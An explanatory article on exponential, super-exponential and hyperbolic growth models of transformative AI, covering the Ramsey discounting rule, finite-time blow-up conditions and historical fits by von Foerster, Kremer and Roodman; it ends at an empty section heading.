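# Hyperbolic and finite-time growth models of transformative AI and the valuation of long-horizon investments

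## What is accelerating growth, and how does growth affect the value of the future?

Economic growth is the rise over time in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. In most models of rich countries, that quantity grows by a constant percentage every year. A smaller group of models deals with transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most human work and affects growth at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In many of these models, the percentage itself keeps rising, and in some, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

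The choice between the two kinds of model changes the present value of any investment that pays off decades later, such as a sea wall or a forest. An extra hundred dollars benefits a rich person less than a poor one, so economists value a distant payoff partly by how rich people will be when it arrives. Faster growth makes those people richer, which lowers the value of a payoff of a given size, but it can also make the payoff larger.

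### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, and its doubling time never changes. The doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, at 3% in about 23, and at 10% in about 7.

Economists usually assume that income per person in rich countries will grow by about 2% a year because the United States has grown at about that rate for a century and a half. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts American GDP per person, in constant prices, at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly seventeen-fold rise. Growth averaged 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. GDP per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy had passed its earlier peak. Economists designed the main theories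 of modern growth with this steadiness in mind, and many of their models centre on a "balanced growth path", on which every economic variable grows at a constant rate forever.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe constant exponential growth as a "recent historical anomaly" when viewed over longer time horizons. According to Jones's figures, GDP per person in Western Europe and the United States grew by 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, a rate at which it would take over 450 years to double. Between 1900 and 2006 it grew by 1.94% a year, which cut the doubling time to about 36 years.

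A growth rate can rise once and then settle, or it can keep rising. The recent increase in US productivity growth looks, so far, like a single rise. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson reports that output per hour of work grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022. He leaves open how much AI contributed, since the increase began while AI investment was still small. If the higher rate lasts, GDP per person will be 7% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. That is a substantial gain, but growth would still be exponential, with a shorter doubling time, and productivity would still be growing more slowly than the nearly 3% a year of the 1995–2004 boom.

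Suppose that growth starts at 2% and gains a tenth of a percentage point every year. The first doubling of output takes 22 years, the second 14 and the third 11. After 40 years the economy is about 5 times its starting size, against 2.2 times under steady 2% growth. Growth is called super-exponential when, as here, the percentage rate keeps rising and eventually exceeds any constant rate. Output in this example is still finite at every date. It would reach infinity at a finite date only if the growth rate rose more strongly with the size of the economy.

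### Capital, labour and technology

Where such a feedback could come from depends on what goes into production. Economists usually write output, Y, as the joint product of capital K (machines, buildings, computers), labour L (hours of work) and technology A (the knowledge that determines how much the other two can produce). A common form is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where α is roughly capital's share of national income. Jones reports an average American capital share of 34% between 1948 and 2000, rising to nearly 39% by 2012, so a third is a fair round number. With α at a third, doubling capital and labour together doubles output, while doubling capital alone raises it by only about 26%.

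People can increase the stock of capital by reinvesting output, but they can't do the same with labour, and this difference matters a great deal for growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call inputs that can be increased this way accumulable. If a country saves a fifth of its output and spends the savings on machines, the machines raise output and therefore the next year's saving. The size of the workforce, however, depends mainly on births, migration and retirement. Reinvestment also barely increases the supply of land.

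Capital cannot drive growth by itself because the supply of labour is fixed. Each doubling of the capital stock raises output, and therefore saving, by about 26%, but it doubles the number of machines that wear out every year. Eventually all saving goes towards replacing them, and the capital stock stops growing. Lasting growth in income per person then has to come from technology that makes each hour of work more productive, which Trammell and Korinek put at about 2% a year in the developed world since the Industrial Revolution. US data are consistent with this. Output per hour in private business grew by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013, and Jones attributes 2.0 percentage points of that to technology, or more precisely to whatever is not explained by growth in capital and workers' skills.

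AI matters to this argument because a machine that can do a worker's job is capital, and people can use output to buy more of it. An economy could then accumulate labour, or a substitute for it. In the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would make growth accelerate, though he expects "weak links", essential tasks that improve slowly, to delay the gains.

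### Present value and the discount factor

To compare a payoff in 2066 with a cost in 2026, economists convert the payoff into its present value, the amount today that is just as good. *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) describes this as a trade in which someone gives up consumption today for one extra unit at a future time t. The largest sacrifice worth making is the discount factor, D(t). If D(40) is 0.3, it is worth giving up at most 0.3 units today for a guaranteed unit in 40 years.

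The discount rate, r, is the speed at which the discount factor shrinks as the date recedes. When r is constant,

D(t) = e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. (Compounding once a year gives the similar formula 1/(1+r)^t.) A project that pays out over many years needs no further theory. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, treat it as a bundle of one-year projects and add up their present values.

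One candidate for r is the real interest rate, the interest rate minus expected inflation. The argument for using it is that the money could be invested instead. Masoliver, Montero and colleagues (2018) explain in *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* that a dollar invested at rate r becomes e^(rt) dollars by time t, so a bill of X dollars due at that time is equivalent to e^(−rt) × X dollars now. In June 2026, according to Freeman and Groom, inflation-protected British government bonds yielded about 1.7% over 10 years and 2.2% over 30. At a steady 2%, 45 pence invested today grows to a pound in 40 years.

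### The Ramsey rule

A market interest rate shows the terms on which people can trade present for future consumption, but not why those terms hold or how they would change if growth changed. Economists explain both with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who published a theory of optimal saving in 1928.

The formula assumes that extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer. If consumption per person is c, one more unit is worth c^(−θ), where θ, called inequality aversion, sets how fast that value falls. Doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra unit to them if θ = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if θ = 2. A second number, ρ, is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which well-being is discounted only because it comes later.

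Take the trade again. Giving up D units today costs D × c(0)^(−θ) in well-being. Receiving one unit at time t brings c(t)^(−θ), which pure time preference scales down by e^(−ρt). The trade is exactly fair when the two sides are equal, so

D(t) = e^(−ρt) × (c(t)/c(0))^(−θ)

If consumption grows at a constant rate g, then c(t)/c(0) is e^(gt), and the whole expression becomes e^(−(ρ+θg)t). Comparing this with e^(−rt) gives the Ramsey rule:

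r = ρ + θg

The discount rate is pure time preference (ρ) plus inequality aversion (θ) times the growth rate of consumption per person (g). Consumption and output grow at the same rate if people save a constant share of their income. In an idealised economy, the real interest rate would equal this discount rate, because people who could earn more than ρ + θg by saving would save more until the return fell. Greaves points out that actual markets need not reach this rate, since investors count only the returns they receive themselves.

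The two terms in the rule have different justifications, and much of the debate over discounting concerns only ρ. Ramsey himself called discounting later well-being "ethically indefensible", as quoted in the HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise*. The usual argument for his view is impartiality, since curing a headache does the same good in any year. On the other side, Greaves reports the economist Kenneth Arrow's calculation that, under plausible-looking assumptions, setting ρ to zero would oblige the present generation to save over two thirds of its income for people who will be richer anyway.

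The second term, θg, reflects changes in wealth over time rather than impatience, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* calls it the "wealth effect". Someone who gives present and future people equal weight will still prefer to give a unit of consumption to the poorer of two generations, which under steady growth is the present one. If consumption is shrinking, the effect reverses. With θ = 2 and consumption falling by 1% a year, the wealth effect is −2%, which raises the value of goods delivered later.

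The rule assumes that everyone alive at a given date consumes the same amount, a simplification Greaves considers "far from innocuous". It applies only to projects too small to change the growth path and, in the form above, only to payoffs that are certain.

### The steady-growth benchmark

In a convenient benchmark with ρ = 1%, θ = 2 and growth of 2% a year, the discount rate is 1% + 2 × 2% = 5%. A guaranteed payoff of 1 in 40 years is then worth e^(−2), or about 0.135, today. Most of the reduction comes from growth. People 40 years from now consume 2.23 times as much, so an extra unit does about a fifth as much good for them (1/2.23² ≈ 0.20). Pure time preference (ρ) reduces the value by another third, to about 0.135.

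These values are within the range economists use, but the resulting rate is fairly high. The current British rate for public projects of up to 30 years is 3.5%, which is the sum of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1 × 2% for the wealth effect and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Freeman and Groom recommend lowering expected growth to 1.5%, raising θ to 1.25, and subtracting half a percentage point for the chance of rare economic disasters. The result is 1.875%, which they round to 2% for a riskless payoff after comparing it with bond yields and other evidence. They consider 1 to 1.5 the plausible range of θ for the UK. Using 1.25 instead of 2 in the benchmark lowers its rate to 3.5% and raises the value of the 40-year payoff from 0.135 to 0.247.

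A difference of a point or two matters this much because it compounds. Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point raises the value of a payoff 10 years away by about 10%. It raises the value of a payoff 40 years away by nearly 50%, and multiplies the value of one 100 years away by 2.7. The best-known example is the dispute between the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus over how much to spend on limiting climate change. Greaves traces it almost entirely to their discount rates, 1.4% for Stern and 5% for Nordhaus. A benefit a century away is worth about 25% of its face value at Stern's rate and 0.7% at Nordhaus's, a ratio of nearly 37 to 1.

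Each extra percentage point of growth raises the discount rate by θ points, or two points when θ = 2. The values below are calculated with ρ and θ at their benchmarks and differ only in the constant growth rate.

| Growth per year | Discount rate | Value today of 1 in 10 years | In 40 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.905 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.741 | 0.301 | 0.050 |
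| 2% | 5% | 0.607 | 0.135 | 0.007 |
| 3% | 7% | 0.497 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

Growth of 3% instead of 2% thus removes more than half the value of a fixed payoff 40 years away. Some applied work already adjusts the discount rate as growth forecasts change. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), for instance, applies the Ramsey rule to each year's projected growth. But ordinary forecasts vary within a narrow range. Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the possibility that AI could push world growth above 30% a year. In one of their models, growth settles at a much higher constant rate, while in another, where doubling every input more than doubles output, the growth rate keeps rising.

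## What separates exponential growth from growth that becomes infinite at a fixed date?

Whether accelerating growth ends in infinity depends on how strongly the growth rate responds to the level already reached. Let A stand for that level, whether of output, technology or AI capability. In the simplest model with such a response, A changes at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^(1+ε)

where k is a positive constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, k × A^ε, so the feedback exponent ε sets how much the growth rate rises as A does. With ε = 0, the growth rate is k at every level and growth is exponential. With ε = 1, the growth rate doubles each time A doubles. With ε below zero, it falls as A rises. At ε = −1, for instance, A gains the same amount every year. Every positive ε, however small, makes growth hyperbolic, and A then becomes infinite at a finite date.

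### Solving the hyperbolic equation

Moving every A to one side gives A^(−(1+ε)) dA = k dt. Integrating from the starting level A0 at time zero gives

(A0^(−ε) − A^(−ε)) / ε = k × t

As A grows, A^(−ε) shrinks towards zero, so the left side can never exceed A0^(−ε)/ε. The right side rises by k every year. It reaches that maximum at a definite time, t*, and at t* the level A has to be infinite. If g0 = k × A0^ε is the initial growth rate, then

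t* = 1 / (ε × g0)

A(t) = A0 × (1 − t/t*)^(−1/ε)

growth rate at time t = 1 / (ε × (t* − t))

The growth rate at any moment depends only on ε and the time left before A becomes infinite. Each doubling of A multiplies the time left by 2^(−ε), so each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite span.

If growth starts at 2% a year and ε = 1, then t* is 1/0.02, or 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and the infinite series of doubling times adds up to 50 years.

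| Year | Level under steady 2% growth | Level under hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 10% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |

After ten years the exponential and hyperbolic paths differ by about 2%, less than the error in many historical estimates of output. Nearly all of the difference builds up in the last decade.

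Faster initial growth brings the date closer. Kendiukhov applied the same formula to AI in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020). In his model, AI capability doubles every 18 months, a continuous growth rate of about 46% a year, until AI matches its human engineers and takes over their work. From then on ε = 1, and capability becomes infinite after 1/0.46, or about 2.2, years. He offered these figures only as an illustration because they depend on a very rough comparison between computers and brains.

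The value of ε matters as much as the initial growth rate. All the paths below start at 2%.

| ε | t* (years) | Level after 20 years | Level one year before t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 1.50 | about 10^27 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.56 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 1.67 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.24 | 5 |

Steady growth would give 1.49 after 20 years, so over a human generation a path with ε = 0.1 is almost indistinguishable from an exponential one. A weak feedback delays the infinity but spreads the growth out, so A is already enormous a year before that date. With a strong feedback the infinity comes early, and A may be only a few times its starting level until just before it. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec described how the infinity moves ever further into the future as ε approaches zero, and disappears only when ε is exactly zero and the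 formula becomes an ordinary exponential.

### A test for any growth equation

Nothing obliges the growth rate to follow a power of A. More generally, dA/dt = f(A) for some function f, and a simple argument then shows whether A ever becomes infinite. When A is rising by f(A) a year, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times over the whole climb gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

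If the integral converges, its value is the date on which A becomes infinite, but if it grows without limit, A stays finite at every date. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this the blow-up condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He adds that f must be positive at every level of A, since otherwise A would stop growing at some finite level.

For the hyperbolic equation, the integral is A0^(−ε)/(εk), which equals 1/(ε × g0), the date found above. For exponential growth, the integral is proportional to the logarithm of A, which has no upper limit. Each doubling takes the same amount of time, so A cannot double infinitely many times by any fixed date.

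Between these two cases lies growth that outpaces every exponential without ever blowing up. Take

dA/dt = A × log A

with A starting above 1. The growth rate is log A, which eventually exceeds any constant, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), and this too has no upper limit, although it rises absurdly slowly: when A is 10^100, log(log A) is still only 5.4. The solution is A(t) = A0^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially.

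Moravec used the variant A × (1 + log A), under which A stays finite at every date. If growth again starts at 2%, A reaches 1.9 after 25 years, 3.4 after 40 and 5.6 after 50, when the hyperbolic path in the 50-year example becomes infinite. A is about 600 after 100 years, against 7.4 under steady growth, and about 190 million after 150 years.

A small change to the growth equation can determine whether A becomes infinite at a finite date. Moravec found that squaring the factor (1 + log A) is enough to make this happen again. Ord shows that multiplying A log A by log(log A) gives a triple exponential, which remains finite at every date, and that one can keep adding logarithms in this way indefinitely. Raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date.

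Economists often call exponential growth a knife-edge case because it requires ε to be exactly zero, and double-exponential growth might seem a similar curiosity because the gap between exponential growth and finite-time blow-up is so narrow. Ord replies that this reasoning assumes a power law. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, then growth proportional to A log A follows directly. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already defended the same form in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge. Ord concedes that a modest tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth back below the gap. His main reason for considering super-exponential growth without a blow-up likely is that each round of AI improvement takes time.

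### Type I and Type II singularities

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) distinguish a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate increases without bound but is finite at any moment, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. Double-exponential growth is therefore Type I and hyperbolic growth is Type II. Trammell and Korinek use the same labels and treat both types as more extreme than a fall in the growth rate or a single permanent rise in it.

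Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example of each type. For Type I, they suppose that machines can do every task in producing goods, so output is technology times capital, or A × K. If people save a share s of output and technology improves at a constant rate g, output grows at g + s × A, ignoring depreciation. If g is 2%, people save 20% of output, and a unit of capital initially produces 0.3 units of output a year, growth starts at 8%. It reaches 14% after 35 years, when technology has doubled, and 26% after 70 years. The growth rate rises exponentially, so output follows a double exponential.

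Their Type II example instead automates research, so new ideas come from capital and existing ideas, with dA/dt = K × A^φ and φ above zero. If capital rose exactly in step with ideas, K could be replaced by A, giving the hyperbolic equation with ε = φ. Capital actually grows more slowly than ideas, but A still reaches infinity at a finite date. In suitable units, capital grows at the rate A/K and ideas at the rate (K/A) × A^φ. The product of these rates is A^φ. Since ideas grow faster than capital, their growth rate must exceed the square root of this product, A^(φ/2). Growth at the rate A^(φ/2) would already be hyperbolic, with ε = φ/2, and A grows faster than that.

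The distinction also clarifies popular forecasts. According to Aghion, Jones and Jones, Vinge appears to have predicted a Type II event, whereas Kurzweil, who forecast a singularity around 2045, seems to mean the start of a Type I acceleration.

### Why modellers do not take the infinity literally

No economy can produce an infinite quantity of goods, and Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes A will really become infinite. The usual view is that the equation stops describing the world before t*. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff already held this view when he published one of the first such models in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985).

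Solomonoff assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years, and that the pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once AI could do their work, spending on computers would in effect add scientists, and the larger community would make computers cheaper still. In his equations, the community's growth depends on the square of its size, so the community becomes infinite at a date that depends on spending. If a year's budget, at initial prices, buys AI equal to the whole human community, this takes just under 5 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations", and named the endless fall in computing costs as the weak assumption. He called infinity "a bit high", but a hundredfold increase within the 11 years of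 the tenth-budget case seemed very likely to him.

Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) reaches the same mathematics from the assumption that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as it had for decades. If computers add it at a pace proportional to their own speed, speed follows the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1. Moravec considered the assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic", since new inventions often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. But he found the infinity hard to remove even when he weakened the assumption.

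Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes an argument for excluding such results from the start, on the grounds that knowledge should neither become infinite at a future date nor have been zero at a past one. A positive ε violates the first condition and a negative ε violates the second, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg rejects the premise that a simple model must hold for all time. He points out that the equations of gravity also contain infinities, which physicists treat as marking the limits of the theory rather than as a reason to discard it.

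Exponential growth cannot continue forever either. As Sandberg notes, the volume a civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, even if it expands at the speed of light, and any exponential eventually outgrows a cube. But the two models fail at different dates. Suppose that output can never exceed 100 times its present level. Steady 2% growth would reach that ceiling after 230 years, and the hyperbolic path in the 50-year example would reach it after 49 and a half. Growth would probably slow somewhat before reaching the ceiling, but the hyperbolic equation could still be accurate for most of the 50 years and most of the rise. So t* is best read as a date before which factors outside the model must start to determine growth.

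The meaning of an infinite value also depends on what A measures. Ord gives the example of the average time an AI system works before making a mistake. This average can become infinite without paradox, because that only means the system has stopped making mistakes at one kind of task. It would not imply infinite intelligence, let alone infinite output. If A becomes infinite at t*, so does log A, so taking logarithms does not change the date.

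### Rising growth rates are not enough

Ord warns that a steady rise in the growth rate need not lead to infinite growth at a fixed date, although the paths look alike at first. Suppose some measure of AI capability, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, A follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and some three trillion times after two, but it never becomes infinite. Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each month, and so rises only with the square root of log A, a weaker feedback than the one behind a double exponential. The earlier example of an economy whose growth rate gains a tenth of a percentage point a year has the same form.

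A more specific sign of hyperbolic growth is that one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t*, because the growth rate is 1/(ε × (t* − t)). In the 50-year example, it falls from 50 at the start to 25 at year 25 and 10 at year 40. In Ord's monthly example, it falls from 10 to 5, 3.3 and then 2.5, so the decline keeps slowing. If the growth had been hyperbolic, a rise from 10% to 20% in one month would have left only one more month before infinity.

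Even a perfect straight line would cover only the levels observed so far, while the blow-up test depends on growth at all levels up to infinity. Slow growth over a finite range only delays the date, and fast growth over one range does not guarantee that growth will stay fast. Ord therefore concludes that, without strong assumptions about f, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up. He still counts a growth rate that rises with the level as some evidence for an explosion, and one that falls with it as some evidence against. Hyperbolic curves fitted to the historical record have the same limitation.

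The speed of growth is also a poor guide. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI development as self-amplifying when each small improvement in research ability leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. More computing power or more researchers can make progress fast without amplification, and amplification can begin too weakly for anyone to notice. Burtsev would instead estimate, over successive generations of AI, how much each improvement adds to research productivity and how quickly further progress gets harder.

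## Has economic growth accelerated this way in the past?

Economic growth is much faster today than a few thousand years ago, and most reconstructions show it speeding up as population and output rose. Researchers disagree about whether the acceleration followed the hyperbolic equation or came in a few large jumps. They also disagree about how much anyone can learn from estimates for periods when nobody counted people or output.

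### The 1960 population forecast

The best-known hyperbolic fit describes world population rather than economic output. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) assembled 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and his co-authors argued that people can communicate and so cooperate against nature, which might make a larger population grow faster.

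They fitted the hyperbolic equation to the estimates and got a feedback exponent ε of about 1.01. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. It reached infinity in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the paper's title gave the date as Friday the 13th. They wrote that people would by then be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

They probably did not believe this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, who meant it as a tongue-in-cheek warning against projecting past trends and a call to limit population growth. When the date passed, world population was around 8.3 billion, the figure given in DeGeurin (2026), *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

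Decades passed before the forecast was visibly wrong. The values below compare the fitted curve with population figures from the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 study, *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Decade | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth | Population at end of decade, curve | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
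| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |

Population growth peaked in the 1960s at about 2.0% a year, whereas on the curve it would have kept rising. But population had started above the curve, and it stayed there long after growth began to slow. In 1987 *Science* published a piece by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell below the curve only around 1993, according to bdnews24.com's *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026). Anyone tracking the number of people instead of its growth rate would have noticed the break about 25 years late.

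### More people, more ideas

Kremer gave an economic explanation for the hyperbolic pattern. Inventing an idea takes the same resources however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas, and technology grows at the rate q × P, where P is population and q is research productivity per person.

The other half of his model comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population grows until it presses against the food supply. Better technology then leads to more people instead of richer ones. Because land is fixed, extra workers add less and less to output, which limits how many people a given technology can support. If land's share of output is λ, that number is proportional to A^(1/λ). With λ at a third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Combining the two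 halves gives

growth rate of population = (q/λ) × P

which is the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1. More people produce more ideas, more ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

Kremer tested this using population estimates ranging from 125,000 people in 1 million BC to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 900 million in 1800 and 5.3 billion in 1990. He compared the population growth rate in each of 37 intervals with the population at the start of that interval. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual growth, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The fitted line put growth close to zero at zero population, as the model predicts.

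A correlation between two rising series is weak evidence by itself, because technology might have accelerated for reasons unrelated to population. Kremer calculated that, in that case, technology would have to grow about eight times as fast each time it doubled to match the population data. Nothing like this happened in the twentieth century. He also compared societies that had no technological contact with one another and found that those with more land, and therefore larger initial populations, had faster technological progress. This result does not depend on the shape of any curve over time.

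The Malthusian half of Kremer's model also has independent support. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Ashraf and Galor found that between AD 1 and 1500, better technology and more productive land went with denser populations but not with noticeably higher incomes. The history blog post *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* objects that institutions mattered as well, and that the Roman Empire seems to have made ordinary people better off. Kremer's model can accommodate this, because the income at which population stops growing may differ between countries, and the feedback requires only that better technology eventually produces more people.

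### Roodman's model of world output

Population is only a proxy for the size of an economy. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modelled world output directly. Simplified, his equation is

growth rate of Y = s × Y^ε + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s measures how strongly reinvested output raises growth, and δ covers steady outside influences such as depreciation. The shocks accumulate. An epidemic that delays an important invention changes everything that follows, so the model gives a range of probabilities for output at each date instead of a single path.

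Roodman estimated ε at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using output estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019. This value implies that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The model fits the data closely, with most observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. Projected forward from 2019, it gives a probability of about 10^(−69) that output never becomes infinite, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, his colleague Tom Davidson reports that the model gives a 50% chance of world growth reaching at least 30% a year by 2043, compared with 3% or less in standard extrapolations.

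Recent growth has been far too slow for those dates. On a smooth hyperbolic path with ε = 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have grown by a factor of 2.6 between 2000 and 2019, and annual growth would have reached 6.5% by 2019. According to Roodman, output only doubled over that period, or grew about 3.6% a year. Starting from 3.6% growth in 2019 with the same ε moves the date of infinite output to about 2069.

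Growth has been steady for longer in the richest countries, and American income per person has not grown at a sustained accelerating rate since 1820. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Roodman acknowledged that a model with several variables might better reproduce the stable growth of recent decades.

Roodman nevertheless considers steady growth harder to explain than accelerating growth. If output can be used to increase every input, including technology, his equations almost never produce constant growth. One explanation is that a steadily growing population supplies ideas at a steady pace. But American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same rate. He therefore cannot rule out that two centuries of steady growth are a temporary departure from a longer acceleration, or a transition to slower growth.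 He takes the infinity in his model as a sign of instability in either direction, since explosive growth can turn into collapse if it destroys natural resources that production needs.

### A sequence of exponential eras

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different reading in 2000. As Roodman summarises it, Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials, each growing at its own constant rate. The faster ones started so low that they took far longer to noticeably affect the total. In this model, growth is roughly steady within an era and accelerates only when a new source of growth overtakes the old one, as farming and industry did.

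By Kremer's figures, population doubled about every 200,000 years before 10,000 BC, and about every 940 years between 5000 BC and 1750. World output most recently took 19 years to double. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, between 50 and 200, output would double every one to five months. Hanson projected a doubling time measured in days.

The farming era fits the hyperbolic account poorly. Population grew by about 0.07% a year between 5000 BC and AD 1, and by about 0.06% a year between AD 1 and 1500. Population was 34 times larger at the start of the second period than at the start of the first, so the feedback should have produced much faster growth. Some of the shortfall reflects disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol invasions, which Kremer marks in his table. Even so, growth did not clearly accelerate over these 6,500 years, which fits Hanson's steady eras better.

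Roodman argues that the farming and industrial revolutions look like "gentle undulations" around a straight line when output and the time remaining until 2050 are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A long standstill followed by a sudden take-off can also come from a single feedback process. In one of his simulations, an economy stays almost flat for a very long time before growth explodes around 1800. When he lowered the starting level of technology and capital by a third of one per cent, the same economy never escaped poverty. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) likewise uses a single growth model to produce thousands of years of nearly flat living standards followed by a dramatic rise.

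There have been only two or three major transitions, too few to show which account is right. But the two accounts imply different warning signs. On a hyperbolic path, growth should rise visibly for decades before it becomes extreme, whereas in Hanson's account it could stay near 3% a year until a new source of growth takes over.

### How reliable are the data?

Estimates of world output before 1820 rely heavily on estimates of population. *Estimating World GDP* (DeLong, 1998) combined Kremer's population figures with the economic historian Angus Maddison's world estimates of income per person, which began in 1820. For earlier dates, one of DeLong's methods inferred income from population growth, assuming a constant relationship between them. Any acceleration in the population figures therefore carries over into output. At least two later hyperbolic fits used DeLong's data, so they do not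 independently confirm Kremer's result.

The oldest population figures are rough. Scholars produced many of them by multiplying the area people inhabited by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers, so migration into empty continents appears as growth even if technology did not improve.

Kremer replies that random errors would hide the pattern instead of creating it. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. A bias shared by the scholars who compiled the figures would be more serious, but Kremer's main source assumed that population jumped after great inventions and then levelled off, not the pattern he found. Dropping all data before 200 BC barely changed his estimate, from 0.52 to 0.54 percentage points of growth per billion people, but using a sample of 11 evenly spaced dates raised it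 to 1.11. The evidence that larger populations grew faster is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular strength of feedback.

The modern data cause a different problem. Population was 1.6 billion in 1900 and more than three times that by 1990, so a few twentieth-century observations cover most of the population range and largely determine the slope. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens Kremer's relationship. The new observations are few, but they include the largest populations ever recorded, which have grown at lower percentage rates.

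### Why the feedback loop broke

Kremer's loop works only if extra output leads to more people. It did at low incomes, but as countries became richer, parents began to have fewer children (the demographic transition). When wages are higher, parents give up more income to spend time raising children. Better technology also increases the value of education, so parents invest more in each child and have fewer of them.

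World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) suggests that fertility is now probably too low to keep population constant in the long run. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for halving the birth rate, and today's rate is slightly less than half the 1960 level, according to bdnews24.com.

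The fuller version of Kremer's model predicts this break. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to keep income per person from rising, but people can have only so many children. Income per person therefore eventually rises, and once families are rich enough, they choose to have fewer children and population growth falls. Technology can still improve after that, but extra output no longer increases the number of potential inventors.

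Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, argues that AI might restore the loop by turning money into researchers. If machines could do the work of inventors, the loop's history before 1960 would be more relevant than the steady growth since.

Even then, the strength of the feedback, ε, could not be inferred from the historical record. Past estimates of ε reflect how people, farmland and ideas interacted. In an economy of machines, ε would depend on how much labour a unit of output could buy and how quickly new ideas became harder to find. A close historical fit also does not provide a reliable date for the singularity. Von Foerster's margin of five and a half years and Roodman's probability of 10^(−69) both depend on the fitted equation continuing to hold, and population growth stopped following von Foerster's equation within about two decades.

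## How could AI make growth accelerate again?

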